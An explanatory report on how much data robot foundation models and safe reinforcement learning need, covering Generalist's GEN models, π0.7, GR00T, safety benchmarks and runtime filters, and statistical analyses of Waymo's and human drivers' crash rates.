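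| α | Data needed to halve the error | Starting from 270,000 hours | Time at 10,000 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 1.1 million hours | about 1½ years |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times as much | 276 million hours | about 530 years |

A company can use a law like this in planning, to estimate how much another million hours of data would reduce the error. The law can't hold forever, though, because it allows the error to fall to zero. People fold the same shirt in different ways, and no amount of data will reveal which way the next person will choose.

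Prediction error also differs from task success. Suppose half the demonstrators reach around a mug on the left and half on the right. If the policy outputs a single movement, the one with the lowest average squared error goes straight into the mug. Generalist uses a second measure that is more sensitive to this problem, and also tested the models on real robots. More pretraining raised the success rate when each model had only 5.6 hours of task data. But the best results, up to 99% on some tasks, came from full pretraining plus more than 550 hours of task data.

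NVIDIA (2026) measured scaling directly by task completion for an earlier model, GR00T N1.7. Training on 20 times as much human video (20,000 hours instead of 1,000) more than doubled the robot's average completion rate.

### GEN-1 and one hour of robot data

By April 2026 Generalist had over half a million hours of recordings from people wearing sensing devices. Digitec's *Robot folds laundry, packs parcels* describes these devices as grippers that capture small hand movements and images. Generalist pretrained its GEN-1 model on the recordings, without any robot data. For each new job, the model then needed about one hour of data from the robot to learn both the task and the robot's body.

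Generalist gives success rates for three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns are the best evidence for pretraining, because they compare the same kind of model with and without it. The rise from 64% to 99% has several possible causes. GEN-1 had more data and computing power, but Generalist had also improved the training methods, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and changed how the model runs on the robot. GEN-1 is also faster, folding a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0.

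For a factory manager, collecting one hour of data per task is a great improvement on collecting 550 hours. The manager doesn't have to collect the other half a million hours, which are shared across all tasks. But a 99% success rate still means one failed box in a hundred. Generalist acknowledges that some jobs need a higher rate and that not every task it tried reached 99%.

### What 1,800 blocks can show

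Generalist also reports long runs in which nobody had to step in. The zero-failure bound gives the highest failure rate that each run leaves open at 95% confidence:

| Run | Length | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17%, or 1 in 600 |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5%, or 1 in 67 |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.4%, or 1 in 29 |

"Failure" here means that the robot needed human help, so dropping a block and picking it up again doesn't count. This definition works for blocks but not for wine glasses, which can break when dropped.

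The bound also assumes that someone decided in advance which run would count. If a company films several runs and publishes the longest, the calculation no longer holds. A robot with a true success rate of 99% has a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes in a row without a failure. If it makes five separate attempts at 200, the chance that at least one is perfect is about 51%. The box run is therefore what one would expect from a robot that fails once in a hundred boxes. At the same 99% success rate, the block run's 1,800 successes in a row would happen about once in 70 million attempts, so selection can't plausibly explain it. The robot must be considerably more reliable than 99% at packing those blocks.

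This is good evidence that the hardware and the policy can keep working for hours, and a factory that packs the same blocks at the same kind of table could reasonably rely on it. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because all the trials used the same table, camera position and set of objects, and none tested what the arm does when a child reaches for a block. Even a perfect record on a task where nothing can go badly wrong is little evidence of how much damage a rare failure would cause elsewhere. Testing safety requires putting the robot in situations where it could break a limit and counting how often it does.

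GEN-1 sometimes improvises in ways it was not specifically trained to, for example by shaking a bag to settle an object inside or reaching for something that falls. These actions often rescue a task, but its developer, Generalist, notes that they can also be a liability, because what counts as success depends on the user and includes avoiding things the robot should not do.

### A new task from one demonstration

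GEN-1.5, from August 2026, can attempt a new task after seeing it done once. The user records a 3- to 12-second demonstration with handheld grippers and puts it into the model's 30-second memory, which leaves the network unchanged. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% over ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. The average rises to 83% after ten small updates to the network with five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations.

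This makes the robot far more taskable, because an owner who can't program can still show it what to do. But testing now takes far longer than teaching. Ruling out a 1% failure rate requires 299 trials in a row without a failure. At 12 seconds each, they would take about an hour, not counting the time to put everything back between trials, and a policy that succeeds 59% of the time has almost no chance of passing.

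A demonstration can also be ambiguous. After being trained to put a single block into a bowl, the model sometimes went on to sort the blocks by colour. It also removed a sheet of paper that covered the bowl, and sometimes put it back. When given a banana instead of the brush used in the demonstrations, it swept with the banana. Each of these may be what the owner wanted, but a robot that tidies a desk without being asked could also put somebody's papers out of order.

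Opacity makes such behaviour hard to predict. Generalist can't explain why its model became able to learn from one example, since it never trained the model to do so. One of its guesses is that physical work contains many repeated cycles, which the model learned to continue. Another draws on research that links the same ability in language models to the way some items in language turn up in bursts. The ten updates changed the network's parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model mostly reuses skills it already has. An owner couldn't use the guesses or this measurement to predict which skill the model will use next.

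### Teaching π0.7 by talking to it

Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, teaches its model π0.7 new tasks mainly with words. The model has about five billion parameters and trained on demonstrations from many kinds of robots, videos of people, material from the web, and recordings of earlier models at work, including their failures. Each recording has labels for speed, quality and mistakes, so the user can ask for fast, high-quality work with no mistakes. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) found in *π0.7* that without these labels, adding lower-quality data could make the model worse at folding laundry, but with them it kept improving.

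In one experiment, a robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data. The robot failed when given only the name of the task, but succeeded when a person talked it through steps such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The researchers then used these spoken instructions, without any teleoperation, to train a second policy that gives the instructions automatically. With this policy, the robot did the task alone about as well as it had with a human coach.

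The model also folded shirts with a large two-armed industrial robot, although its training included no laundry data from that robot. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced teleoperators who had folded shirts with other robots but never with this one. The comparison is a fair test of transfer, but it doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person does by hand. π0.7 usually succeeded 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones.

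π0.7 also pays more attention to its instructions than earlier models did. Ai and colleagues asked it to put rubbish in the bin for dishes and dishes in the rubbish, the opposite of what its training data showed. Earlier models mostly carried on with the usual arrangement, while π0.7 often did as it was told.

Sources disagree about how new the air-fryer task was. Physical Intelligence found two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some episodes from an open dataset. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the open dataset an arm opens an air fryer's drawer and places a bottle inside, which is close to the supposedly new task. Physical Intelligence considers those episodes quite different from the task, and argues that it makes no practical difference whether a skill comes from generalisation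 or from a mixture of similar examples.

Whether π0.7 combines general skills or reproduces behavior from a similar recording may not matter to the owner of one air fryer, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the robot will do with the next appliance. Success with an air fryer is some evidence about a toaster if the model combines general skills, but only about air fryers if it reproduces a recording. Nobody can tell which it does by inspecting the network, and the training data are so large that Ai and colleagues find it hard to say which tasks are new. A developer can still learn something by removing data and retraining. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of the robot data, performance on unfamiliar tasks fell much further than when they removed a random 20%.

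### Is robotics still short of data?

Generalist declared in its GEN-0 announcement that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Results from GR00T 2 support this view, at least for tasks that suit the model. The robot had not practised the 50 tasks in the test, but NVIDIA had picked them from those on which the model exceeded 80% success after five demonstrations, as Infobae reports. The robot succeeded in 40% of attempts with no demonstrations, 71% with one per task and 95% with five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total, and the fine-tuning took about half an hour on one gaming graphics card. The selection of tasks almost guaranteed a high final figure, and the test does not show how many tasks suit the model.

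The roboticist Ken Goldberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the shortage is still enormous. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, quotes his figure of a "100,000-year data gap", which is how long a person would need to read all the text used to train large language models. GEN-1's 57 years are a tiny fraction of that. However, the comparison assumes that robots need as many years of handling objects as language models need of reading, and nobody knows whether they do. Goldberg also argues, more convincingly, that eight hours of demonstrating yields only eight hours of data, so the supply grows no faster than the number of people paid to produce it.

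The argument relies throughout on sources with commercial interests. Generalist sells robot models, and Oana Jinga, who told Lichtenberg that the industry doesn't have enough data, co-founded Dexory, which sells the data its warehouse robots collect.

Some researchers hope to overcome the limit with simulation. The Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated practice in 94,200 different scenes, and the resulting policy could put a real apple on a real plate. The institute left for later work cloth, food and tight-fitting parts, where the sim-to-real gap is widest.

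Another approach is to use general-purpose AI models. According to 易, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of two-armed tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on another robot test, RoboLab-120. But Astra needed 18.56 seconds for each decision, which is far too long to catch a sliding plate. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) describes a system in which a reasoning model divides a job into steps and checks progress while GR00T 2 moves the arms. Together they assembled three kinds of toys in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts each, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone. Some failures therefore come from poor tracking of progress through a job, and more hours of folding and gripping demonstrations may not be the best way to prevent those.

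The two sides disagree partly because they are considering different tasks. For short jobs at a table, a few minutes or an hour of new data is now often enough, so it is no longer true that every task needs hundreds of hours. The evidence that the shortage is over is weaker for jobs that are long, involve delicate contact or require very high reliability. GR00T 2, for example, has no sense of touch and can fail to detect a half-turned screw. The household study also suggests that some of the most useful data can't be collected in advance, because the robot has to make its own mistakes first.

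Robots at work would produce a lot of this data, but companies will only buy robots that already work reasonably well. Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild, described this to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem. Construction Physics adds that few learned robots do real work yet, and that their recordings are repetitive, which makes them less useful for training. Repetitive recordings are useful for safety testing, however, because they are direct evidence of how often a policy fails under a particular customer's conditions. If a robot handles ten thousand nearly identical boxes, the policy learns little after the first few hundred, but the rest still help measure its failure rate.

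Factories are using these models despite both obstacles. NVIDIA says that Foxconn uses GR00T 2 to automate server manufacturing, Siemens is evaluating it for industrial use, and Nexuni is trying it on laundry. In these workplaces, a manager can choose the job beforehand, fix the camera in place and count the failures. The robot's manufacturer has none of these advantages in a home kitchen where the owner makes up new tasks.

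## How much data it takes to respect a safety limit

A success rate measures how often a robot finishes its task, so a robot that clears a table but knocks the salt shaker onto the floor still counts as successful. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a set of safety tests for robot models, therefore sorts runs into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. A robot that stops with half the plates still on the table has failed safely, and its owner may well prefer that to an unsafe success.

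Policies often complete a task while breaking a safety limit. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked simulated runs against up to eight limits. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot pressed on something with more than 200 newtons, tilted a carried object by more than 15 degrees or moved an unrelated object by more than 5 millimetres. Fifteen policies completed over 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18–28% of their runs broke at least one limit. In a simulated kitchen, 38–56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one. A more capable policy can also be less safe. GR00T N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than that of the older OpenVLA, but 28% of its runs were unsafe, compared with 22.6% for OpenVLA.

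Fan and colleagues based their thresholds on safety standards, hardware limits and earlier tests, but few owners would consider it an accident if a salt shaker moved 6 millimetres. With looser thresholds, fewer runs would count as unsafe.

### Reward with a limit on cost

The theory of reinforcement learning treats safety as a constrained decision problem. At each step the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1, as before, and also a cost between 0 and 1, for instance when its arm presses too hard. The aim is to find the policy π that

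maximises V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b,

where V_r and V_c are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost, and b is the limit. With γ = 0.99, each total can again reach 100 points. The limit applies to the average over many runs. A policy that costs nothing in 99 runs and 100 points in the next one averages 1 point, the same as a policy that costs 1 point every time.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many samples this takes for two standards of safety. Both require a reward within ε points of the best that the limit allows. The relaxed standard lets the cost exceed the limit by up to ε, and the strict standard doesn't let it exceed the limit at all. Apart from logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples are of the order of

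relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

for S states and A actions. The relaxed figure is the same as for learning with no limit. The strict figure also depends on the slack ζ, which is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest possible policy. If the limit is 15 points and the safest policy costs 5, the slack is 10.

The strict standard takes 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) times as many samples as the relaxed one. For γ = 0.99 and a slack of ζ = 10 points, this ratio is 1/(0.0001 × 100) = 100. The earlier example with 1,000 states and 10 actions needed about 10 billion samples, so it would need about a trillion under the strict standard. A robot that acts ten times a second would take some 3,200 years to collect them. The ratio rises to 10,000 with a slack of 1 point and falls to 1 with a slack of 100 points, at which the limit rules nothing out.

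The agent needs the extra samples because it must leave a safety margin. It has only estimates of its costs, so to be sure of staying below b it must aim for a lower target, b − Δ. It can reach that target by following the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of its runs. It loses at most 1/(1 − γ) points of reward in each of those runs, so the average loss is at most Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)). To keep the loss within ε, the margin can be no larger than ε(1 − γ)ζ, and the agent must estimate its costs to within about that amount. In the example, it must estimate them to within 0.1 points instead of 1, and ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many samples. Vaswani and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

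If the limit is zero, no policy can get below it, so the slack is also zero and the formula gives no finite number. The theorem therefore doesn't cover "never break anything", the rule owners would probably like best.

Vaswani and colleagues assumed a simulator that can start from any state. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, proved bounds with the same pattern for an agent that learns by acting. Their guarantee covers only the final policy, so the agent may exceed the limit while it learns. Their measure of violations during training also lets cautious episodes offset dangerous ones, so a low total doesn't rule out episodes in which a robot injures someone. As with the formula without a limit, neither result can be used to predict how much data a robot with a camera needs, but both suggest that respecting a limit takes a lot of data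 when tasks are long and even the safest behaviour comes close to the limit.

### More demonstrations on a cluttered table

In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) studied how objects unrelated to the task affect a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0, a predecessor of π0.7, to pick, move, stack and place objects, using 42 demonstrations per skill on a table with no other objects. They then trained a second version with 45 cluttered scenes per skill added to the training data. The test had 216 arrangements with up to 16 unrelated objects, and any contact with one of these counted as a collision.

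| Result | Clean scenes only | Clean and cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 47% | 65% |
| Successful runs without a collision | 33% | 48% |
| All runs with a collision | 38% | 27% |

Doubling the data reduced the share of successful runs with a collision only from 30% to 26%. Rasouli and colleagues doubt that more data alone will solve the problem, because the gain was modest even with a fixed set of unrelated objects. However, they tried only one increase in data, so we can't tell from the experiment how much another 45 scenes would help. They also didn't train a version with 45 extra clean scenes, which would have separated the effect of clutter from the effect of more data.

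### Learning a geometric constraint from examples

Foland, Cohn and colleagues (2025), in *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?*, varied the quantity and quality of demonstrations. In their simulation, two robot arms lift a box from a table onto a shelf. The grippers must keep the same position relative to each other, or they may drop the box or pull it apart. The policy has to learn this rule from the demonstrations alone.

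The 200 original demonstrations followed the rule almost perfectly, because software locked the grippers' relative position while a person steered. Foland and colleagues then made three worse copies by adding a slow random drift, which in the worst copy averaged about 2 centimetres. They trained 16 policies, using 50, 100, 150 or 200 demonstrations at each of the four quality levels, and ran each policy 200 times. The table gives the average position error in the movements the policies chose:

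| Quality of demonstrations | 50 demonstrations | 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.38 cm | 1.22 cm |
| Worst | 1.74 cm | 1.30 cm |

Four times as much clean data reduced the error by only 12%. If every further fourfold increase did the same, halving the error would take about 2,400 times as much data, or nearly half a million demonstrations. Four dataset sizes are too few for a reliable forecast, but the trend is discouraging for anyone hoping to meet a precise limit by collecting more of the same kind of data.

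Quality mattered more for finishing the task. The policy trained on 50 clean demonstrations more often kept both grippers on the box until it reached the shelf than the policy trained on 200 of the worst. The mildest drift did no harm, perhaps because it showed the policy some slightly wrong positions.

On a real robot, a policy trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded in 73% of runs, with an average error of 0.81 centimetres. Soft grippers absorbed many of the small errors. A success rate does not show such errors, but they could do damage if the load were stiff and fragile.

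### Why accidents are missing from the data

The policies in both experiments learned only from examples of what to do. Examples of what to avoid are much harder to collect. If a robot breaks something at one table in a thousand, its developer needs about 100,000 tables to record 100 breakages, which would take four months at AutoEval's rate of 850 trials a day. If the robot improves to one breakage in ten thousand, recording 100 would take over three years. Each example also requires breaking at least one object, and nobody can ethically collect examples of a robot injuring people.

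Developers understandably stop a robot just before it collides, which makes the shortage worse. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, explain that the recording then ends in a "safe-yet-infeasible" state. The robot hasn't hit anything yet, but it is moving too fast to avoid the obstacle without outside help. A method that treats every recorded state as safe may teach the policy to enter such states.

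Their method, PROCO, replaces the missing accidents with simulated ones. A language model turns a written description of the danger into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe, erring toward unsafe. PROCO checks this program against a few real violations and many safe recordings, and asks the language model for a new version if the program misses a violation or flags too many safe states. PROCO also trains a world model, uses it to simulate short continuations of the recorded runs, and keeps those that end in an unsafe state. From these it learns which recorded states lead to unsafe ones.

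Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks with simple robots, such as steering a small car around hazards. They removed every violation from the training data, keeping only 100 unsafe samples per task to check the labelling program. An existing method, FISOR, met the benchmark's safety standard on none of the tasks. With PROCO added, it met the standard on 15, and the average violation score fell from 10.70 to 0.60, where 1 or less counts as safe. The average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14. Some of the lost reward had come from breaking the rules, so the drop overstates the loss in useful performance, but a robot that stays safe by leaving most of its task undone isn't much use.

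The result shows that a verbal description can replace many examples of accidents, at least in simple simulations. This works only if someone can describe the danger in advance, which is easier for a line the agent must not cross than for everything that can go wrong in a kitchen.

### Coverage and volume

*HubEgo-100K* (2026), which presents a dataset of video from head-mounted cameras, describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues on when more demonstrations stop helping. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations for each combination of environment and object. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, 1,600 in total, succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new places. In the simulated tasks of *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), more demonstrations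 of a single task often failed to raise the success rate and sometimes lowered it.

The kind of variety in the demonstrations matters. *DiscoDemo* (2026), which generates robot demonstrations automatically, found that success depended more on the dataset's overall coverage than on how many ways it showed to do the task from a single starting position.

These studies measured success, but the same reasoning applies even more to safety, because dangerous situations are rare in ordinary recordings. Suppose a child reaches across the table in one recording out of 10,000. Doubling a dataset of 10,000 recordings then adds one more example. A developer who instead records 50 staged reaches with a dummy hand gets 50 examples. But the staged examples may differ from what real children do, and the developer has to think of the situation first.

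There is no general figure for how much data an agent needs to perform safely. The amount depends on which harms count, where their thresholds lie, how often they can be allowed to happen, and how confident the developer wants to be. It also depends on the length and variety of the tasks, the margin below the limit, and how well the data cover dangerous situations. A separate program can do some of the work of avoiding harm, so the amount also depends on how much of that work is left to the learned policy.

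### Checking each action before it happens

A runtime safety filter is a program that checks every action the policy proposes and overrides the dangerous ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a common design. Engineers supply a backup policy, such as braking and then holding still. The filter predicts the state the proposed action would lead to and checks whether the backup could still prevent a failure from there. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over. A robot that starts in a recoverable state therefore always stays in one. This holds however the policy chose its action, even if the policy is a network that nobody can interpret.

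According to Gao and colleagues, the filter does depend on a safe starting state, an accurate model of how the robot moves, corrections that the motors can carry out, and up-to-date estimates of the robot's situation with known margins of error. They add that a shared fault, such as a loss of power, can disable both the policy and the filter. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) points out that a filter can misjudge how safe the robot is when conditions differ from those its designers assumed. For example, if the camera misses a wine glass, the filter will approve the movement that breaks it.

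Even a rough filter can prevent many collisions without any training data. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six agents that follow verbal directions through simulated buildings. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of each agent's successful runs included a collision. They then added a guard that uses depth cameras and a memory of where the agent got stuck. The guard blocks any step forward that would bring the agent within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, turns the agent towards a clear path and returns control to it. In a version of the simulator where obstacles stop the agent, the guard cut colliding steps by 62% to 98% for the five agents tested with it, and raised their success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points.

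The depth images and movement history also predicted collisions better than the policies' scores for their options did. But the guard offers no formal guarantee, and after three blocked steps in a row it lets some risky steps through so the agent doesn't get trapped.

Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, kept a robot arm in familiar situations with a filter that steers it back towards positions where the camera can see the target and the policy's vision network recognises the view. On a simulated table with a lookalike object, the filter raised one policy's success rate from about 50% to 79% without retraining. The experiment measured success rather than damage, and the method assumes that nothing new blocks the view of the target.

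A filter also needs a definition of failure, which can change with the place and the task. Ahmed and colleagues note that spilt liquid is a serious hazard in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory. Fan and colleagues had to switch off their tilt limit for the task of putting a bottle into a wine rack, because the bottle has to lie on its side. A taskable robot therefore needs a way to tell which limits apply to each new instruction.

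## Self-driving cars and the miles needed to show safety

A passenger can give a driverless taxi only one kind of instruction, a destination. The car chooses the route, lane and speed, under much the same limits whatever the address. It is therefore taskable only in a narrow sense, but that narrowness makes its safety much easier to measure than a household robot's. Every trip is a sample of the same activity, and a crash on any trip is a failure. Police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, which provides a standard for comparison, and companies in the United States must report their automated cars' crashes.

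### The RAND calculation

The best-known estimate of how far such a car must drive comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. They started from the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, the zero-failure bound gives the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher:

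n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12½ years.

A run like that would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Suppose their true death rate is 20% lower. With λ_h for the human rate and λ_c for the cars' rate, the distance needed to show the improvement is

n = λ_c × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ_h − λ_c))² ≈ 11 billion miles.

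The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer at 5%. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Without the 0.842, the required distance falls to 5 billion miles, but the test then misses a real improvement half the time. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, small improvements take far more miles to prove, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

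Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles:

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

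The arithmetic is correct, but most of the simplifications make the numbers too low. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013. They treat deaths as independent, although one crash can kill several people. A common alternative test bases the 5% error rate on the human death rate rather than the cars', which raises the 11 billion miles to about 13 billion. The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini wrote in a discussion with Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

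However, the estimates of billions of miles assume that self-driving cars are only modestly safer than human drivers. A larger improvement would take fewer miles to show. Human drivers would cause about 6.3 deaths in 580 million miles, so two deaths or fewer over that distance would be enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that a self-driving fleet has a lower death rate. A fleet whose true death rate was 80% lower would have an 87% chance of meeting that limit.

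### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxis of Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They did so in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. This is the latest release, and its rates and percentages imply roughly these numbers of crashes:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
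|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

The counts include every crash in which something hit a Waymo in traffic, whoever was at fault. The estimated reduction is 95%, but with only three serious crashes the true figure could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Three is also a minimum, because Waymo lists a serious crash as "unknown" until it has the police report.

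The human benchmark starts as the number of police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways, divided by the miles people drove there. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% rather than 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys.

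The benchmark counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A self-driving taxi's record has to be compared with the second figure, because the first would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

### Why deaths are still an open question

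At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo's cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in these cities over that distance. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability's incident tracker lists this as the first fatal crash involving a truly driverless car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car struck him, according to *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix. The figures do not include a third death, in Dallas in August 2026. Police said a car struck the man first and threw him against the Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

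Two fatal crashes in 271 million miles are compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3 per 100 million, more than twice the national death rate. The units don't match exactly, because one crash can kill several people or involve several vehicles, but the range is too wide for this to matter. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths. It has already had as many fatal crashes as the 580-million-mile test would allow, so it will probably need considerably more miles than that.

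Waymo points out that its software doesn't speed, drink or look at a phone, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. The drop in serious injuries also suggests that deaths will fall, but not necessarily in proportion. The two fatal crashes are presumably among the three serious ones in the table, whereas only a small minority of human drivers' serious crashes are fatal. A robotaxi can avoid most of the crashes its own driving would cause and still be involved when another driver speeds into a queue of cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

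Zipper (2026) considered the question open in January, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. He is still right about deaths, but the evidence for fewer injuries is now strong in the cities where Waymo operates.

### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo did the analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it because the crash reports are compulsory and Waymo lists the ones it counted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, also compared Waymo's cars with human drivers itself, over about 50 million driverless miles, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The first figure varied from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The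 researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and they relied on Waymo for the mileage, which companies don't have to disclose.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objections that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that Waymo's record therefore mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. But such braking mostly prevents a car from hitting the one ahead, and Waymo's largest gains are at intersections. An insurance study of 25 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for cars of all ages and 90% lower than those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

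*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Empty cars lower the injury figures because they have no occupants to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. The extra driving matters more. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile it carries a passenger, its reduction in injury crashes per passenger mile shrinks from 82% to about 64%, which is still large. This assumes that the human drivers it replaces make no empty trips.

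Traffic injuries across San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). It calls this a 2.6% increase, but those numbers give 0.4%. Waymo had driven about 53.5 million miles there by the end of 2025, which at Waymo's own rates would have prevented about 320 injury crashes over several years. Other changes in traffic could easily hide an effect of that size, particularly if some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. The city's totals are therefore weak evidence against Waymo, though they would become stronger evidence if they still did not improve as the fleet grew.

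Waymo also keeps changing its software, and under Littlewood's rule the miles driven by earlier versions shouldn't count. Waymo answers that most of its miles are recent, and that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology. For injuries, it could give a better answer by testing each version on its own miles. A version with 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would usually need only about 1.7 million miles to show that it is safer than they are, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. It would take about 12 million miles, or three weeks if the whole fleet ran the new version, to notice that it has twice as many injury crashes as the previous one. No version is likely to stay in use long enough for a comparison of deaths.

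### Mapped streets and closed freeways

Waymo maps a city in detail before it carries passengers there, and its record comes from places with hardly any snow. The human benchmark comes from the same places, so the comparison is fair, but it provides little evidence about how safe the cars would be in a snowy city such as Minneapolis in January. The best evidence that the results carry over to other cities comes from Atlanta, where the roads and traffic patterns differ from those of the earlier cities. Over the first 5.4 million miles there, injury crashes were 86% below the human benchmark.

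The published comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to draw conclusions about freeways. Waymo still opened freeway rides to the public. On 5 November 2026, a Waymo car drove into a freeway construction zone in California, and the next day another tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then suspended driverless freeway trips as "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other cities.

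AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo's recall notice lists eleven incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Crash statistics would therefore not have revealed the problem, however many miles they covered. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, had similarly argued that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual situations and minor incidents.

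### Tesla's 10 billion miles

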